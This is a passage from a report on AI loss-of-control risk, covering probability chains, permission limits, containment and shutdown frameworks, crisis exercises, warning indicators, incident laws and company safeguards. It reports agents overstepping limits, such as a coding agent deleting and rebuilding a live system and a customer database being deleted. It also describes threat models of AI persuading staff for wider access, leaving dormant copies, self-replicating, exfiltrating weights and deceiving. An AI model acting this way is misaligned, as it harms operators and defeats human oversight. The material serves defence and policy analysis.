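The multiplication is easy to get wrong because the steps may share a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster like the one in the aquifer example requires five things to happen in a region, and that three-quarters of regions have careful operators and the rest have careless ones.

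| Step | All regions | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent runs the water supply | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Its goal leaves out the reserve | 20% | 5% | 65% |
| Nobody notices in time | 20% | 5% | 65% |
| The backup fails | 20% | 5% | 65% |
| The damage passes $1 billion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Product of the column | 0.2% | 0.003% | 6.9% |

The average risk of disaster across all regions is about 1.7%, more than eight times the 0.2% you would get by multiplying the averages in the first column. It is higher because the failures occur together in the careless regions. Across 100 such regions, the chance of at least one disaster would be 82% instead of 18%, if what happened in one region didn't affect the others.

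Dependence can also lower the risk. If a badly chosen goal caused an early scare, operators might start watching the reserve closely. If that cut the chance that nobody notices from 20% to 5%, the product in the first column would fall to 0.05%.

A chain with many steps can also make almost any event look unlikely, especially if the analyst forgets other routes to the same outcome. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. But a detailed story can seem more plausible than it is, because people forget that every detail has to be true. A chain is most useful for showing which step two people disagree about and which precaution would reduce the overall probability most.

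### How much the estimates are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because without past cases or an accepted theory to calculate from, the numbers are little more than opinions. That criticism is largely right about estimates of extinction risk. But a government still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough. Expert opinion can at least show that informed people don't agree the risk is that low.

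Several forecasts of AI progress have proved too cautious. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026, experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, it had already reached 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), and time horizons have kept growing quickly since.

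These errors are a reason to give more weight to the forecasts that assume rapid progress. The experts thought a tenth of humanity was about 12 times as likely to die by 2030 under rapid progress as under slow progress. The errors don't show that forecasters also underestimate harm, since someone who is wrong about what AI can do may still be right about how well society copes.

Speed is only part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find the rest with 22 people who held opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much after weeks of discussion. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources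 and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of it. However, the two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people will respond. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity, while others expected fast progress to leave too little time. This disagreement matters less for a billion-dollar catastrophe, which could itself be the disaster that prompts governments to act. That may explain why superforecasters, who are usually the most sceptical about extinction, gave a catastrophe of that size a slightly higher chance than the experts did.

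## Evidence on prevention and emergency response

Forecasters disagree about AI risk partly because they disagree about how well people will respond to it. Operators can limit what an AI system can do before they deploy it, and governments can prepare to contain one that escapes control. Nobody has yet had to contain a large-scale loss of control, so the evidence comes from smaller incidents, crisis exercises and emergency stops in other industries.

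### Limits set before deployment

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would make an AI system dangerous, or at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore advise focusing on three things people already control: a system's deployment context (what it is for and where it works), its affordances and its permissions. They show how their review works using an imaginary AI agent that helps run a regional power grid.

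The grid operator starts with the deployment context, which includes both where the agent is used and what it does. Grids are critical infrastructure, but an agent that summarises old maintenance reports could do little harm. One that controls power stations is in a high-stakes context, because a failure would be severe and people would have little time to stop it spreading. The operator also looks for knock-on effects. For example, if the agent lowers the night-time price of electricity, thousands of other companies' agents might start charging batteries at the same moment and overload a line. Stix and colleagues would reject AI for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

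Next, the operator asks whether the agent needs each affordance and what else the agent could do with it. The operator then uses permissions to restrict the affordances the agent does need, following the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. The table shows one possible result.

| Affordance | Does the agent need it? | Permission | What the operator gives up |
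|---|---|---|---|
| Live readings from the grid | Yes | Read only | Almost nothing |
| Control of power stations' output | Yes | Small changes, never below a minimum reserve | Savings from running with less in reserve |
| Switches that disconnect lines or districts | Only to suggest changes | An engineer approves each change and makes it | Speed |
| Settings of protective equipment | No | None | Automatic fine-tuning |
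| Email and the open internet | No | None, but staff supply weather and price data | Help with research and suppliers |

Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might persuade staff to grant them more access. One defence would be to prevent the engineers who work with the agent from changing its permissions. The operator also has to repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change, such as when a new model replaces the old one.

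Human approval is useful only if people have time to think. If an AI agent suggests 200 changes a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes ten hours, and engineers will probably start approving changes without reading them. If the agent can make 180 small changes without approval, checking the other 20 takes an hour.

These limits make the agent less useful. Suppose it would save the operator $40 million a year with full control but only $28 million under the limits. To be worth the lost $12 million, the limits would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $2 billion blackout by more than 0.6 percentage points. The operator can't measure a change that small, but it sees the lost savings in its accounts every year, which adds to the pressure to grant wider access.

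Most of the evidence that limits on AI systems work comes from cases where those limits were missing, as in the break-ins of 2026. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 case in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access rights and denied that the AI was at fault, but either explanation supports tighter permissions.

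Restricting an agent's permissions can block harmful actions whatever its motive, which makes this approach attractive while researchers still disagree about motives. But permitted actions can also cause harm. The system in the aquifer example never exceeded its permissions, and a minimum water level would have helped only if someone had thought to set one.

### Containment after control is lost

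*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. In accidental cases, no AI is working against people. For example, several agents might react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, or drain a shared resource by competing for it. The paper recommends circuit breakers for these cases. These are stops that people prepare in advance and that trigger automatically when a system leaves safe limits. They separate the systems involved, give people time to investigate and are easy to reset.

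In adversarial cases, an AI intentionally undermines human control and may adapt to whatever people try. Officials would then authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they verified that the threat was gone. The framework has three classes of severity.

| Class | Accidental cases | Adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the incident doesn't justify major restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic stops within an organisation | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
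| 1: it justifies major restrictions | National powers to stop AI systems and separate networks | Restrictions on networks and computing power, coordinated between countries |
| 2: it justifies widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across borders | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power |

Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers mostly unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would cause a disaster. After an accident, systems could restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers look for the fault. An adversarial AI, however, might have left dormant copies behind that could become active again when the network is restored.

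The framework is less convincing for gradual dependence on AI, which it treats as accidental. Circuit breakers suit fast-moving events, but dependence grows over years and may never cross an obvious limit. Gruetzemacher also wants a broken circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default. This is sensible for a trading program, but the aquifer region would lose its water unless it had another way to run the pumps.

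### How automatic stops have performed

Gruetzemacher compares circuit breakers for AI with trading halts and emergency reactor shutdowns. Both have a long record, which is good but mixed.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, US share prices fell fast enough to trigger a 15-minute market-wide halt on four days. A later review by the exchanges and other firms found that the halts had worked as intended. They didn't remove the reason for selling, and the S&P 500 still ended 16 March down 12%. China's new circuit breaker did much worse in January 2016. It closed the market for the day twice in its first week, and regulators suspended it after concluding that investors had rushed to sell before it triggered. AI agents that could predict a stop might also rush to act before it, for instance by drawing on a shared reserve just before access closed.

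Automatic shutdowns of nuclear reactors are usually reliable, but they have failed. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the automatic system didn't stop the reactor, and operators had to shut it down manually. Investigators found that the same fault had occurred three days earlier without anyone noticing. At Chernobyl in 1986, a design flaw meant that inserting the control rods briefly increased power in part of the core, so the emergency shutdown probably helped cause the explosion.

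An emergency may also continue after the system is stopped. When an earthquake struck Japan in 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. But their fuel kept producing heat, and all three melted down after the tsunami cut the power for cooling. Stopping an AI system that helps supply water or electricity could cause a similar problem, because people would still need those services.

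These stops all act on something in a known location. A reactor stays in one place, and US exchanges follow a common rule for market-wide halts. Copies of software can be in many countries, under different laws, and a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public. Suppose a shutdown reaches 99% of 10,000 copies of an AI that can replicate itself. If the remaining 100 double every day, there will be 10,000 again within a week. The need for expensive chips would slow this for the largest models, but a containment plan that only one country follows could easily fail.

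*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to an AI that has already spread worldwide: a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses and specialised AI tools. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer finds a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult. The AI tools are still hypothetical, and one that hunted another AI might need to be as unconstrained as its target.

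### The harm a shutdown would cause

Cutting off networks or power could cause a catastrophe even if it stopped the AI. In 2016, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that an internet shutdown would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day per 10 million people. For the United States, that is about $800 million a day, so losses would pass the billion-dollar threshold in about 30 hours. They would probably be higher today because payments, deliveries and hospitals rely more on networks.

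A power shutdown would be far more expensive. The United States uses about 11 million megawatt-hours a day. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the lower value in Stix and colleagues' blackout estimate, a day without power nationwide would cost about $110 billion. It would also kill people. G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone, although power there returned within about a day.

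Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of containment only when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the containment. A practical rule would also have to allow for false alarms and for containment that doesn't work. If a network shutdown costs $5 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage from a real threat, it is worthwhile when officials think the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If the shutdown cost $60 billion, it would not be worthwhile even if they were certain the threat was real.

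Backups make it easier to decide on a shutdown, because they reduce the harm it would cause. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicine and power. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience on the broader grounds that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Backups also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, so a government doesn't need to settle how likely loss of control is before paying for them.

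### What crisis exercises found

In 2025, RAND ran four exercises in which participants advised the US president during a simulated cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Halfway through, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread worldwide (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

Before that, the participants struggled because the right response depended on who had attacked. They wanted to deter further aggression if it was China, but to get China's help with containment if it was a rogue AI, and they thought doing both would be very hard. This is a problem for Gruetzemacher's framework, which depends on telling accidental cases from adversarial ones but leaves detection and verification to later work.

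The participants also found that the government had little ability to shut down only the systems at risk. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, backups for essential services and a channel to China prepared in advance. In one exercise, they realised that the AI might have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response. An outage at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers in July 2022 shows how serious this could be. More than 12 million customers lost service, many couldn't call for help, and the company's engineers depended on the failed network to find and repair the fault.

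Only 17 of the 50 participants in RAND's exercises were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercises are useful for revealing missing plans, but they can't show whether the capabilities participants asked for would work. Smith and colleagues plan to test this by giving some of those capabilities to future participants.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. This was misuse rather than loss of control, but some of the difficulties were similar. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and their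 government had publicly backed that developer. When a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, even putting pressure on the company was no longer an option.

A smaller US exercise in April 2025 did involve a suspected loss of control at a leading AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded there was "no plan, no manual", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

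Studies of government preparedness have found similar gaps. Somani and colleagues note that early detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited independent checking. They recommend regular drills, protection for whistleblowers and containment measures that developers prepare in advance. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". When a member of parliament asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, the minister, Narayan, replied in writing in March 2026 that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

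### Warning indicators

An emergency plan is much more useful if people know when to start it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks, and list seven indicators that loss of control is approaching: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Their warning scale runs from 0, where nobody has seen any of these, to 5, where control has failed and harm is widespread. At Level 1 the indicators appear only in research, and at Level 3 in a consistent pattern across several real deployments.

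The Institute for Security and Technology doesn't take a position on today's level, and its criteria make it difficult to choose one. One possible sign of Level 4, the second-highest level, is that measurable harm has occurred. Read literally, this could put the deletion of Replit's customer database at Level 4. But the institute's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, and the database's owner restored it himself.

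Some of the evidence behind the indicators is also only loosely connected to loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count security flaws in AI-written code as AI pursuing the wrong goal, citing a study that found such flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files. Human programmers write insecure code too, so these flaws are weak evidence that anyone is about to lose control of AI.

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 signs outsiders might be able to observe. They rate two as both feasible to monitor and highly informative. One is transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI. The other is an agent doing far more than its task requires, or using great skill for a trivial purpose. Round-the-clock activity is a less useful sign because it is easy to imitate. They also recommend watching how people respond to an agent, since staff who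 find it helpful may gradually stop checking its work.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience collects transcripts that people share publicly, and its Loss of Control Observatory has documented hundreds of incidents. Collecting these transcripts could help detect new kinds of misbehaviour early, but the number of incidents recorded also depends on what users notice and choose to post.

No one has shown that any of these indicators predicts loss of control. Researchers would need to know how often loss of control follows each sign and how often the sign is a false alarm. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't validate their methods because there are no confirmed cases to test them on. False alarms matter especially when disasters are rare. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a warning sign appears in 90% of years with a disaster and 10% of years without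 one. When the sign appears, the chance of a disaster is only about 8%. That could justify an investigation or a restriction on one system, but probably not an automatic national shutdown.

### What the law requires

The European Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of loss of control before releasing their most capable models, and to explain how they will keep that risk acceptable. They must also report serious incidents within two days for severe disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a major security breach such as a model copying its own weights out of the company, and ten days for a death. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act makes the underlying duties mandatory, and the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models.

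California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours.

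California's reporting duty leaves out many near misses. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic, for instance, found no attempt at concealment.

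The public can't yet judge how well these laws work. Companies' incident reports to the authorities are generally confidential, and California's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The detailed public accounts of the break-ins came from company disclosures and journalists. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts which measures looked most promising, because the effectiveness of such measures was still uncertain.

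### Company safeguards under competition

Many safeguards still depend on companies being willing to delay their own products. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

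The cancellation is evidence that a safety test can stop the release of a valuable product, even when the company has strong competitors. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it doesn't show what the company would do if a problem took a year to fix. A company that cancels a public release could also still use the model internally, where it might have wide permissions.

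In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and its plans for reducing them.

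Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited the February decision. Anthropic has a point, because one company's pause wouldn't stop the others. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The simulated energy users faced a similar problem, since each gained little by saving power alone.

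An agreement that binds all the main developers could change this. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" between countries, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The announcement didn't settle how countries would enforce it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the government may have to wait for the emergency powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found it lacked.
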